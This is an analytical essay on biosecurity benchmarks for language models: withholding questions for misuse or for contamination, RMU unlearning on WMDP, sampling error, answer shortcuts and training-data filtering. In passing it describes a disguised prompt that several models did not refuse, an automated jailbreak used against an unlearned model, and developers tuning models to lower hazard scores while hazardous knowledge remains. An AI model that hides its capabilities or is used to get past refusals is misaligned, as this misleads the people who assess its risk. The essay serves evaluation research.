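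Another problem is that many of the checks involve the same people. SecureBio writes the tests, runs many of them, publishes the scores and decides what to redact. Two of its staff co-wrote STREAM, and it helped develop the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent assessors, which it also follows. If its experts misjudge which skills matter for an attack, the mistake will carry over into the dashboard and the published reports, and the disclosure rules will not expose it. The government bodies that work with SecureBio are well placed to catch such errors. If one of them has a full question set, it could have its own virologists answer a sample and publish how often they disagree with the answer key, without revealing any questions.

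## Two reasons for withholding questions: misuse and contamination

Benchmark makers who withhold their questions usually fear either that an attacker will learn something from the questions or that they will get into a model's training data and make its scores meaningless.

Withholding benchmark questions to prevent contamination is like a school locking away next week's exam paper. Pupils who have seen the paper will score well without knowing the subject, but after the exam the school can hand out copies for practice. Withholding questions to prevent misuse is closer to a bank guarding its vault combination. The combination stays sensitive indefinitely, and a thief can still use it after someone has translated it into another language.

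A benchmark may have a request form or a locked file for either reason, so outsiders often can't tell which one applies. The difference matters because a precaution that works well against misuse may do nothing against contamination, and vice versa.

### Whom to exclude, what to hide and for how long

To prevent misuse, benchmark makers have to keep the questions from people who would use them to cause harm. There may be very few such people, but one is enough to do harm. To prevent contamination, benchmark makers have to keep the questions from programs that copy text from the web for AI developers, and from the staff who choose training datasets. Contamination is usually unintentional, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks measure what people take them to measure, warns that it is likely even when developers act in good faith.

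The reader less likely to misuse the questions can therefore be the one more likely to cause contamination. The biosecurity team at an AI company is fairly safe with regard to misuse, but its employer is the riskiest organisation to give a copy to with regard to contamination. An anonymous amateur can't contaminate anything by reading the questions unless he posts them online, but nobody knows what he wants them for.

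The two concerns also differ in what has to stay hidden. Preventing misuse requires hiding the information in any wording, whether it is an answer, a list of topics, or the fact that most chatbots will discuss a certain subject. When the concern is contamination, the subject matter can be public as long as the questions and answers stay hidden. Changing a few words in a leaked question is not enough to prevent contamination, however. *FictionalQA* (2025), a paper on how models memorise text, notes that fairly small amounts of test material in the training data can inflate scores, whether verbatim or rephrased.

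How closely training text must resemble the test questions to count as contamination is partly a matter of convention. *LiveBench* (2024), which describes a general test of language models, distinguishes training on the test questions themselves from training on similar ones, such as last year's problems from the mathematics competition that supplies this year's questions. Researchers accept training on similar questions as normal, but LiveBench still tries to limit it by keeping the code that generates its questions private.

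Questions withheld to prevent contamination may need to stay secret only briefly. LiveBench's makers hold back new questions for one month. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims that a model is the best, they also replace about a sixth of the test each month, and so all of it roughly every six months. Nobody can set such a schedule for hazardous information. Secrecy stops being useful if the information becomes common knowledge or if a defence, such as a vaccine, makes it much less dangerous, and neither event has a predictable date. The danger can even grow, since a detail that is useless to an amateur today may become useful once laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

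### What each precaution achieves

Seven common precautions differ a good deal in which worry they address.

| Precaution | Against misuse | Against contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an item for good | Strong | Strong, but nobody can use the item |
| Request form | Weak: puts off casual requests and records names | Moderate: keeps the text off the open web if recipients keep their promise |
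| Vetted access | Strong if the vetting is careful | Weak if approved organisations train models |
| Anonymised topic | Moderate: hides where models are weak | None |
| Canary string | None | Moderate: depends on developers looking for it and on the text staying intact |
| Password-protected file, with the password public | None | Moderate: stops programs that collect web text |
| Held-out portion | None, unless the makers held back the hazardous questions | Reveals contamination but doesn't prevent it |

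Only removing questions protects strongly against both misuse and contamination, but it also has the largest drawback, because nobody can use a removed question to test a model. Test makers can avoid this drawback by keeping the questions on their own server and having developers submit models to it. *FictionalQA* mentions this arrangement as a defence against contamination, and it would also work against misuse. But developers may be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model. If the test makers instead send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them.

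WMDP is an exception to the last row of the table. Its reviewers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and those questions can also serve as a held-out set, though not an ideal one for detecting contamination. A gap between public and held-out scores suggests contamination when the two sets are about equally hard. Questions withheld for being hazardous may be harder or easier than the rest, so a gap could come from either contamination or the difference in difficulty.

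### Passwords, archives and held-back questions

Anyone can download the WMDP questions from three places listed on the project's page. Two of the copies need a password, which Li and colleagues print beside the link, and the third, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, does not. The passwords prevent programs that gather text from the web from opening the files. They don't stop an attacker, who can read them on the page, but Li and colleagues had already dealt with misuse by filtering the questions. The page also gives a password for auxiliary texts connected with MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, so the passwords fairly clearly have nothing to do with hazard. The open copy on Hugging Face weakens the protection because those programs can read it without a password.

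GPQA is a set of very hard graduate-level science questions. Marshall and colleagues count about 105 on biology. The questions come in a password-protected archive with a published password, and users are asked not to post them online in plain text. Since the questions are ordinary science, preventing contamination is the only plausible reason for these precautions.

The precaution did not keep GPQA out of every training set. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that, shortly after the language model's release, outsiders examining its published training data found paraphrased GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German. The developers had tracked the model's benchmark scores through a late phase of training but saw no sudden jump on any one test that would have alerted them. They concluded that diluted paraphrases raise a score slowly,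 which looks just like real improvement.

A password can't protect questions once somebody has opened the archive and produced new text from it, and a canary string is unlikely to survive paraphrase and translation. This leak was discovered because the training data was public. The developers then removed GPQA from the average scores of every model in their comparison. Most leading companies don't publish their training data, so a similar leak in one of their models could easily go unnoticed.

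LAB-Bench is a test of practical research skills from the non-profit FutureHouse. FutureHouse published about four fifths of the questions and kept the rest private to check for contamination in the same way as BioTIER's developers. Its reason for withholding them was not that they were more dangerous than the published ones.

LAB-Bench's later history also fits the contamination motive. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models had come close to the maximum score or passed human level on several parts of the original benchmark. They publicly released a harder successor on Hugging Face, with more than 1,900 tasks, on which models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower.

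Some of the new tasks need less secrecy because of their design. The 400 questions on DNA and protein sequences come from 20 templates with 20 variants each, and the makers can fill the templates with new sequences at any time. A model that had memorised the published variants would gain little on new ones. Other tasks draw on laboratory protocols that experts supplied. Some of these protocols are unpublished, so a model is less likely to have read them.

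TroubleshootingBench is part of OpenAI's assessment of biological risk, but OpenAI chose its material to avoid contamination. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe short-answer questions about protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work. OpenAI chose these protocols because they are not available online, and it has not released the questions.

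Misuse could still be a reason for keeping the questions private. One thing untrained attackers lack is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Questions about unpublished protocols are a clean test because a model can't have memorised the answers, but releasing them would give people information they couldn't have found elsewhere. The risk depends on the protocol, since an unpublished trick for growing harmless bacteria wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

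### An omitted prompt and an unnamed topic

The stated reason in ABC-Bench is misuse. Liu and colleagues leave out one of their three prompts, the one for disguising DNA fragments, "for safety reasons". They also acknowledge an attention hazard, the risk that publicity will draw people to a dangerous idea even if it adds no new detail. They justify publishing anyway on the grounds that they omitted that prompt, that the tasks test abilities the public literature already documents, and that the paper aims to measure abilities rather than add to them.

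Liu and colleagues' appeal to the public literature is hard to reconcile with their explanation of their results. They say that models did worst on the disguising task because the literature contains no protocol or methods for it. They may have meant that only the general techniques are documented. If their explanation is right, the omission does more to justify publication than the public literature does.

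The omitted prompt also shows that exact wording can matter for misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote it to conceal the task's harmful purpose. Of the eight models they tested, three always refused it, a fourth refused about 90% of the time, and the other four almost never refused. Someone who had the text would have a disguise already tested on eight models, which is more useful than a general idea of the task.

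The two printed prompts could end up in training data, but this would do little damage because a model still has to produce DNA fragments or a robot program that passes an automatic check. It can't do that by recalling a multiple-choice answer.

Both motives apply to BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues describe the theme that nearly all models answered as "anonymized for safety", a precaution that can only be about misuse. Their paper lists and describes the dangerous themes but does not reveal which of them the models fail on.

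The prompts are a less clear case. The paper prints nine examples, three from each set, including the most dangerous set. Marshall and colleagues evidently thought a few of these were safe to show, and a request for dangerous information gives away much less than a question with its answer key. For the rest, they mention the risk of contamination, since developers with access might train with the benchmark in mind. But a complete collection of 398 dangerous requests written by specialists would also be a convenient list of things to ask a poorly protected model, so both motives probably apply.

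### When one word covers both

Test makers often call such material "sensitive", which could refer to either misuse or contamination. SecureBio's FAQ for scientists who contributed questions includes an entry on whether the project could cause any harm. Nearly all of the answer is about how to ensure that the test isn't used to train a model. It mentions "the potentially sensitive nature of biological methods" and describes rules that keep the questions out of training data. One rule forbids contributors to use language models when drafting questions, presumably because the text would then pass through an AI company's systems.

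Mixing these two reasons is understandable for a hazardous test, because contamination can itself add to the risk of misuse. A model that trains on the questions may score higher and also learn some of the dangerous knowledge. The effect may be small, since a few hundred questions are a tiny part of a training set, but it is a reason to guard such a test more carefully than a harmless one.

In the same FAQ, SecureBio reserves the right to publish nothing, but says under another heading that the question dataset may be part of the publication. A contributor couldn't tell from these statements what would have to happen before SecureBio released the questions.

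A harmless test can stay private permanently. Suppose a university writes a quiz on ordinary laboratory skills and keeps it private to keep the scores valid. Three years later every leading model gets 95%, so the quiz is no longer informative. Releasing it would harm no one and would let outsiders check the answer key. But if the file is labeled "sensitive", the staff who inherit it will probably keep it private.

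The opposite mistake is to publish a hazardous test once it is saturated, on the plausible grounds that information every leading model can supply is hardly secret. A published answer key checked by experts would still help an amateur, because a model may refuse to answer or give a wrong answer that the amateur would not recognise as wrong.

People also disagree about when a test is saturated. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 called VCT saturated because the model had beaten the human experts. They think this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. Under a rule that saturated tests become public, VCT would have been due for release by Anthropic's standard even though Ho and Berg considered it far from saturated.

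Test developers who confuse the two motives can also give a test to a company that could train on it. A large AI developer would pass most checks for misuse because it is a known organisation with secure computers and its own biosecurity staff. Those checks do not prevent contamination, so SecureBio needs a separate rule against training on its tests.

*Measuring what Matters* explains that developers who keep choosing the methods that do well on a benchmark gradually fit their models to it, even if they never train on its questions. On hazard tests, developers may want low scores. A company that wanted to show its model was safe could keep adjusting it until its score fell, and the adjustments might remove little hazardous knowledge beyond what the questions cover.

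### Omitted details that do not look hazardous

The same ambiguity affects what companies leave out of their reports. Ho and Berg argue that information hazards are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the reports often omit details that seem harmless but important. Their examples include the missing range of scores in Anthropic's trial, the methods testers used to get the best performance from a model, whether those methods were sufficient, and who did the red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour). OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, for example, described red-teaming for biological risk without specifying whether the red-teamers were experts, a detail that seems unlikely to help an attacker.

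The best reply is that one omission can have several reasons, and that explaining an omission may reveal what it protects. An attacker could learn from a scoring guide which steps of a procedure matter, and a developer could learn what to train for, so the guide's owner has two good reasons to keep it private. If Marshall and colleagues had explained why their unnamed theme is so dangerous, they would have come close to naming it. A company that publicly justified each gap in its report would reveal where its most worrying findings lie. Ho and Berg accept part of this. They think the hazard explanation is probably valid for some details, and that how much a company should disclose depends on whether it is writing for the public, other laboratories or policymakers.

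The reply holds for scoring guides and for topics on which models are weak, but not for the range of a scale or the testers' qualifications. It also assumes that the explanation has to be public, but a developer could give it privately to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for secret details. According to Reed and colleagues, several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

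McCaslin and colleagues also allow details to be omitted if they would reveal proprietary methods. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate interest, but it is unrelated to misuse or contamination, and a reader who sees only the word "sensitive" can't rule it out. Developers could reduce the confusion by stating whether each omission is due to misuse concerns, contamination or commercial secrecy. This would sometimes hint at where a danger lies but would usually reveal very little, and an independent body could confirm that the stated reason was accurate.

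### Questions that reveal the motive

Without such marks, outsiders can still learn a good deal by asking the makers of a closed test some practical questions.

- Would you publish the questions once leading models all score near the maximum? Makers who worry only about contamination have no reason to refuse. A refusal suggests misuse, or that nobody has thought about it.
- Would a thoroughly reworded version be safe to publish? Rewording does not make dangerous information safe. It may not protect the scores either, as the GPQA leak showed, but makers who worry only about contamination could publish new questions on the same topics without much concern.
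- Who finds it easiest to get a copy? If AI companies can have one and unaffiliated researchers can't, the makers are mainly guarding against misuse. SecureBio's move from excluding developers to licensing tests to them shifted its emphasis in that direction.
- Is the material already public? If the questions come from papers that anyone can read, the argument from misuse is weaker, although an expert's selection of papers can be a hazard in itself. The argument from contamination is as strong as before, because a model could still memorise the questions.
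- What would you do if the whole file leaked tomorrow? Makers worried about contamination would retire the test and pay for a new one. If the worry is misuse, writing new questions doesn't undo the leak.

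## Testing the public questions against the withheld ones

Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP-Bio, their public question set, is a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge by comparing it with 122 biology questions that their reviewers had judged too sensitive to publish. They scored a model on both sets, removed its knowledge of the public topics, and scored it on both again. If the proxy is good, the two scores should start close and fall together. This appears to be the only published experiment that compares WMDP-Bio directly with questions withheld for their hazard.

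The final paper reports the test for only one model, Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was a modest model even then, scoring 65.5% on the first version of the biology questions, against 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, used an earlier unlearning method and also reported the test for Yi-34B, which is about five times as large. A leftover phrase in the final paper still refers to "both models".

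### How the model was made to forget

The method in the revised paper is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a text and passes on to the next layer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other.
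2. Pick a random direction, which is a list of random numbers as long as the activations, and keep it fixed.
3. Give the trained copy a passage of hazardous text. Measure how far its activations at one chosen layer are from a point some way along the random direction. The squared distance is the forget loss.
4. Give both copies a passage of ordinary text. The squared distance between their activations is the retain loss.
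5. Multiply the retain loss by a weight, add the forget loss, and adjust the trained copy slightly to make the total smaller. Repeat with new passages.

The total is ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖², where x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, and h and h₀ are the activations of the trained and frozen copies. The vector u is the random direction, c sets how far along it the target lies, and α is the weight on the second term.

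An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms compete. Suppose a layer has two activations and the target c·u is (6, 8). Hazardous text produces (3, 1), so the forget loss is 3² + 7² = 58. After some training it produces (5.5, 7), and the forget loss falls to 1.25. The activations on ordinary text have moved from (2, 4) to (2.1, 3.8), a squared distance of 0.05. With a weight of 100, this adds 5 to the loss, but the total has still fallen from 58 to 6.25. A much larger weight would have penalized the same drift too heavily, and the model would have kept more of both kinds of knowledge.

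Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. The later layers were trained on meaningful activations, but on hazardous topics they now receive something close to noise. This probably explains why the altered model does badly on those topics without having learned to refuse.

The earlier method, CUT, had the same two terms but a less arbitrary target. It compared the model's activations on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic, and pushed the model towards the novice activations. The revised method could use a random direction instead, which suggests that disrupting the activations matters more than steering them in a particular direction.

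Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers the question writers had worked from as the hazardous biology text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected general biology papers for the ordinary text, but found that CUT worked better when the two kinds of text were very different. Neither method trains on the WMDP questions, so a falling score can't come from a model learning to get those questions wrong.

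### The scores

| Test of Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, public questions | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| The 122 withheld questions | Similar to the public score | Similar to the public score |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Introductory virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

Li and colleagues chart the withheld scores and say in the text only that they are similar to the public ones. The last two rows come from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. Zephyr-7B kept most of its accuracy on college biology but fell to the level of guessing on introductory virology, as it had with CUT.

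If the model either has the answer to a question or guesses blindly, a score of 63.7% implies that it had the answers to about 52% of the public questions before unlearning, compared with about 8% afterward. Its score on the withheld questions was about the same before unlearning, which implies that a small, openly available model already had the answers to about half of the questions that experts thought too dangerous to print. Either much of that information was in its training data or the wrong options were easy to rule out.

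### How much 122 questions can show

If the withheld questions are a random sample from a much larger pool of equally hazardous questions that the same writers could have produced, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 63.7% on 122 questions, this gives 1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363/122), or about 8.5 percentage points either way. For the 1,273 public questions, it gives about 2.6 points.

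A model can therefore get similar scores on the two sets even if its underlying accuracy on them differs. The margin of error on the difference between the scores is √(8.5² + 2.6²), or about nine points. If Zephyr-7B also scored 63.7% on the withheld questions, its score on the larger hazardous pool could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 72%. By the guessing formula, it would have the answers to between 40% and 63% of that pool.

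The uncertainty matters more after unlearning, when the question is whether the model retains any dangerous knowledge. A score of 31.2% on the withheld questions has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is consistent with both a model that guesses every answer and one that still knows the answers to nearly a fifth of the hazardous pool. The margin on the public set is narrow enough to show that Zephyr-7B still did better than chance.

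The fall in the score is more certain. If the withheld score dropped by about as much as the public one, it dropped by roughly 32 points, with a margin of about 12 points if the two measurements are treated as independent. The true fall could be as small as 20 points or as large as 44, but chance in the choice of questions could not plausibly account for all of it.

These margins are probably too small, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Writers who work from papers often draw several questions from one paper, and a model that has learned that paper may get them all right. Suppose four questions came from each paper and the results within a paper had a correlation of 0.2. The 122 questions would then be equivalent to about 76 independent ones, and the margin would be nearly 11 points. Sampling error matters because a proxy is meant to measure hazardous knowledge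 in general, most of which no existing question covers. Someone who cares only about these 122 questions can ignore it, since the model answered all of them.

Running the same questions many times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio ran an unreleased OpenAI model through VCT at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. The 0.3 presumably describes how much the score varied from run to run. If the 322 questions are a sample from a larger pool of virology problems, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 5.5 points, however often the model answers them.

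### What the experiment supports

The result supports a claim about changes in scores. When Zephyr-7B lost knowledge of the public topics, its score on withheld questions about more sensitive material also fell, as an engineer checking the alteration would hope.

This evidence is stronger than it might seem, for two reasons. Zephyr-7B came out before the WMDP questions, so contamination can't have raised its public score. Li and colleagues also tried many settings of their unlearning method, presumably judging them in part by the public scores. Settings that suited the public questions could have done much worse on the withheld ones, but the scores stayed close.

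The experiment also offers weak evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the withheld ones, since the two were similar both at about 64% and at about 31%. It can't show whether the two sets rank models in the same order, because it used only one model. Even with the two models in the first version, the rankings would have had a 50% chance of matching by luck.

In their announcement of the benchmark, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that unlearning "successfully removes model knowledge" on both sets. A low multiple-choice score can't establish this, because the knowledge may remain in the model without showing up on the test. Their paper reports two checks for such remaining knowledge. In one, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read the right answer from the model's activations) did only slightly better than chance. In the other, an automated jailbreak that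 broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours.

Both checks used public questions or prompts adapted from them, and the jailbreak used only one biology prompt. Neither shows much about what further training could bring back, and further training did restore the cybersecurity knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a paper on testing unlearning, argues more generally that a benchmark needs a precise boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Without one, a tester can't tell real forgetting from suppression, or whether the unlearning has damaged nearby knowledge. The paper proposes indirect questions that require several steps of reasoning, since a model may fail a direct question and still be able to work out the answer. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying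 on WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

### Other reasons the scores could fall together

The public questions and the 122 withheld ones had the same writers, threat models and format, and they formed one pool until reviewers separated them by hazard. A model will usually score about the same on two sets of questions from one pool, and any habit of the writers, such as making the correct option the most detailed one, would raise both scores. Because the reviewers split the pool by hazard, the result suggests that the hazardous questions were no harder for Zephyr-7B than the rest. But it is weak evidence of how the model would score on hazardous questions written by another team with a different view of the threat.

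The hazardous text used for unlearning is a more serious problem. It includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and Li and colleagues don't specify whether it also includes the papers behind the withheld ones. Some overlap is likely, since a single paper can easily yield one question that is safe to publish and another that isn't. Scores on the withheld questions could therefore fall because the model unlearned the papers behind them, which would not show that removing the knowledge tested by the public questions also removes the knowledge tested by the withheld ones.

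*SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, roughly checked how well the hazardous texts cover the public questions. It searched the texts for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer and found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The biology figure can overstate coverage because a match needs only one word anywhere in the collection, even an ordinary one such as "protein". On closer inspection many matches were coincidences, and *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the texts.

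If that is right for biology, RMU must have affected a good deal of knowledge that the texts did not contain, because it brought the public score close to chance. This helps Li and colleagues in one respect, since RMU could have lowered the score on the withheld questions in the same way even if the texts did not include their source papers.

However, the same finding also supports another explanation, that RMU damages a model's knowledge of anything resembling virology. Accuracy on introductory virology questions, which come from a general academic test and were not withheld as dangerous, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. That fall would have predicted the collapse on the withheld questions just as well as the WMDP-Bio results did. The experiment therefore does not show that WMDP-Bio is a better guide to hazardous knowledge than an ordinary virology test.

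This may not matter to a company that only wants the dangerous knowledge gone, since it might accept a model that is useless for virology. But a more precise method that spares ordinary virology might remove the public WMDP topics and leave the hazardous details, and the RMU result doesn't rule that out.

Later research still relies on the public questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP and retained knowledge by accuracy on MMLU. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), another unlearning paper, does the same with the biology and cybersecurity questions. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but if a new method lowers the WMDP-Bio score, the evidence that it also removes more hazardous knowledge comes largely from the 2024 experiment, which used a different method.

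### What a stronger test would look like

A better experiment would test several unlearning methods on many models of different sizes and from different companies. Li and colleagues already had some of the material. In the first version of the paper, they tried three other methods on Zephyr-7B, which left its public biology score between about 45% and 60%, but they report results on the withheld questions only for their own method. Partial removals are particularly informative because the withheld score may or may not fall along with the public one. When a method removes nearly everything, both scores fall to the 25% expected from guessing, so they have to match.

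The comparison would also need more withheld questions. With 122, two models whose true scores differ by five points would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five, if their errors were independent. Cutting the margin of error to four points would take about 600 questions. People who had no part in writing the public set should write the new questions, based on their own account of how an attack might proceed. The texts used for unlearning should not include any of the new questions' source papers.

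The closest example of the many-model design comes from outside biology. *GreekMMLU* (2026) describes a test of general knowledge in Greek with a public part and a private part meant to resist contamination. Across the models tested, the correlation between public and private scores was above 0.98 in every subject area (1 is a perfect linear relationship), so the public scores predicted the private ranking very well. But neither a high correlation nor a matching ranking shows that the models scored equally well on both parts.

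A high correlation is also easy to get when models differ greatly in general ability, because a strong model does better than a weak one on nearly every subject. To find out whether the public hazard questions help predict withheld scores beyond what general ability predicts, the researchers would have to give every model a general test as well and control for its score. If the public and withheld scores have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of g with the general test, the correlation that remains is (r − g²)/(1 − g²). With r at 0.95 and g at 0.80, it is 0.86, so the public questions do add information beyond general ability. With g at 0.95, it falls to 0.49, and much of the original correlation came from differences in general ability. For unlearning, the equivalent control is a harmless virology test, which would show whether the withheld score follows the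 WMDP-Bio score more closely than it follows general virology knowledge.

The public questions have been online since March 2024, so newer models, unlike Zephyr-7B, may have trained on them. A gap between a newer model's public and withheld scores could therefore reflect contamination instead of a real difference in knowledge. Newly written questions in the public style, kept private until the experiment is over, would help distinguish these explanations.

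Finally, someone other than the benchmark's makers should run the test. SecureBio already runs restricted biology questions on unreleased models, and in the OpenAI test it saw no refusals that could have lowered the score. But it would be an awkward choice, since several of the WMDP paper's coauthors worked there. A government AI institute with its own virologists would be more independent.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all this, or even to have repeated the original experiment. Li and colleagues released their code and models, so anyone can rerun the public half, but the other half requires the 122 withheld questions. The Center for AI Safety could, at very little cost, run those questions on a few dozen open models, including some altered by other groups' unlearning methods, and publish one percentage for each. This would use dozens of models, rather than one, to test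 the claim that the public set is a reasonable proxy, without revealing any question or topic.

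## What high and low scores on public questions show

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

WMDP-Bio scores are harder to interpret than results on the theory part of a driving test. If people pass the theory test because they know the rules and fail because they don't, a fail shows that someone shouldn't be driving, though a pass doesn't show that they can park. On WMDP-Bio, a model can get questions right without knowing the biology, and a developer can push a score down while leaving dangerous knowledge in place.

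### Right answers without the question

An answer shortcut is a feature of a multiple-choice question that lets someone guess the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. One example is option length. In WMDP-Bio, the longest option is correct 42% of the time, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). This is probably because question writers have to add detail to make the right option strictly true, while a wrong option can be short. Options such as "All of the above" are another shortcut, because they are usually correct.

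The same paper reports that Gemma 2B, a very small model, answered 172 questions correctly whatever order the options came in. On 39 of those, it still chose the right option in every order when the researchers left out the question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that prefers the same option in every order will be right a quarter of the time by luck when there are four options, and 39 is 23% of 172.

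*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a larger test in which three openly available models received only the answer options for each WMDP-Bio question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Contamination can't account for Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

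All three models were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as open to shortcuts and called the other 868 the robust subset. Luck explains some of the 405, but not most. Three independent guessers would all be right on about 20 questions, and even three models that always made the same blind guess would be right on only about 318.

A model that gets a question right from its options alone may still be using real knowledge rather than a trick. One example question that O'Brien and colleagues print is about what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves. Only one of the four options is a true statement about the enzyme, so a model trained on a virology textbook can choose it without seeing the question, using less knowledge than the question was meant to require.

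*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests of all kinds, found that models did slightly worse on items with real shortcuts than on other items, but much better on items that they could answer from the options alone. The rule used in *Deep Ignorance* therefore probably removes many easy questions along with the flawed ones, so scores on the robust subset fall partly because the remaining questions are harder.

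### The same question with no options shown

O'Brien and colleagues also built a fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model the question followed by the text of one option, as if that were the answer.
2. Measure how probable the model finds that text, and divide by its length.
3. Do the same for each of the other three options, separately.
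4. Count the option with the highest result as the model's answer.

In the fill-in version, guessing still scores 25%, but the options are hidden, so the model can't compare them or choose the one that looks the most careful. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "All of the above" as an option or those asking which of the following is worst. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 of these, which left 1,076. The robust subset has only 868 questions, so at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions must remain, but hiding the options keeps the model from using those shortcuts.

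An invented question about baking shows the difference. It asks what a baker gains by cutting the top of a sourdough loaf before it goes into the oven, and the options are:

- A: A sweeter crust
- B: A controlled split, because the loaf expands in the oven and would otherwise tear at its weakest point
- C: A saltier crumb
- D: A shorter rise

In the ordinary format, a model with no knowledge of baking can pick B because it is by far the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. It would probably pick B even if the question were removed. The fill-in format produces numbers like these, where a number closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

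| Option | Model that knows no baking, per word | Model that knows baking, per word |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| B | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| C | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| D | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The ignorant model now wrongly answers A, and the knowledgeable model answers B. Dividing by length matters because every extra word makes a text less probable. For the knowledgeable model, the total is −27 for B, which has 18 words, and −6.6 for D, which has three, so it would have chosen D without the division.

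### How far the scores fall

O'Brien and colleagues ran seven small models on each version. Four of them show the pattern.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
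| Their own unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

If a model either has an answer or guesses blindly, Llama 3.1's scores imply that it had the answers to 63% of the full set, 53% of the robust subset and 28% of the fill-in questions. The order of the models also changes. Gemma-3 4B is eight points ahead of the unfiltered model on the full set but level with it on the fill-in version, so a comparison using only the published questions would have shown a lead in knowledge that may not exist.

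The fill-in scores are probably too low, just as the ordinary ones are too high. A model that has learned the answer may still assign a low probability to the test's wording if it would phrase the answer differently. Llama 3.1's true score presumably lies between 28% and 63%, which is a wide range. All seven models are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, so their results don't show how much of a leading model's score would remain under fill-in scoring.

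High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores of 78% to 86% for four openly released models. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives about 82% and describes the result as typical of frontier models. Amazon did not base its judgement on that score, and also ran studies of how much the model helps people. If most current models score about 80%, that score can't identify the dangerous ones.

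Li and colleagues were therefore right about high scores, though they gave only one of several reasons. They worried that a model might have the knowledge without the reasoning to use it, but a model may also have less knowledge than its score suggests. A model's knowledge is also a poor guide to its behavior. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models and found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 among the models' chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to misuse, and the harmfulness of their output.

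### Keeping the biology out of the training data

Testing the other half of the claim requires a model that lacks the knowledge. An unlearned model is a poor candidate because it was trained on the material and may still retain it in some form. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained new models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents about dual-use biology removed.

The blocklist for both filters came from the forget corpus of WMDP-Bio, a collection of biology papers that researchers must apply to access. A language model processed about 15,000 of the papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. After some pruning, 6,178 terms remained. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller final batch with more science in it. The weak filter treated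 the main data the same way, but in the final batch a second program restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless, which cut removals to 5.0%.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach that total, so filtering did not shorten their training.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
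|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
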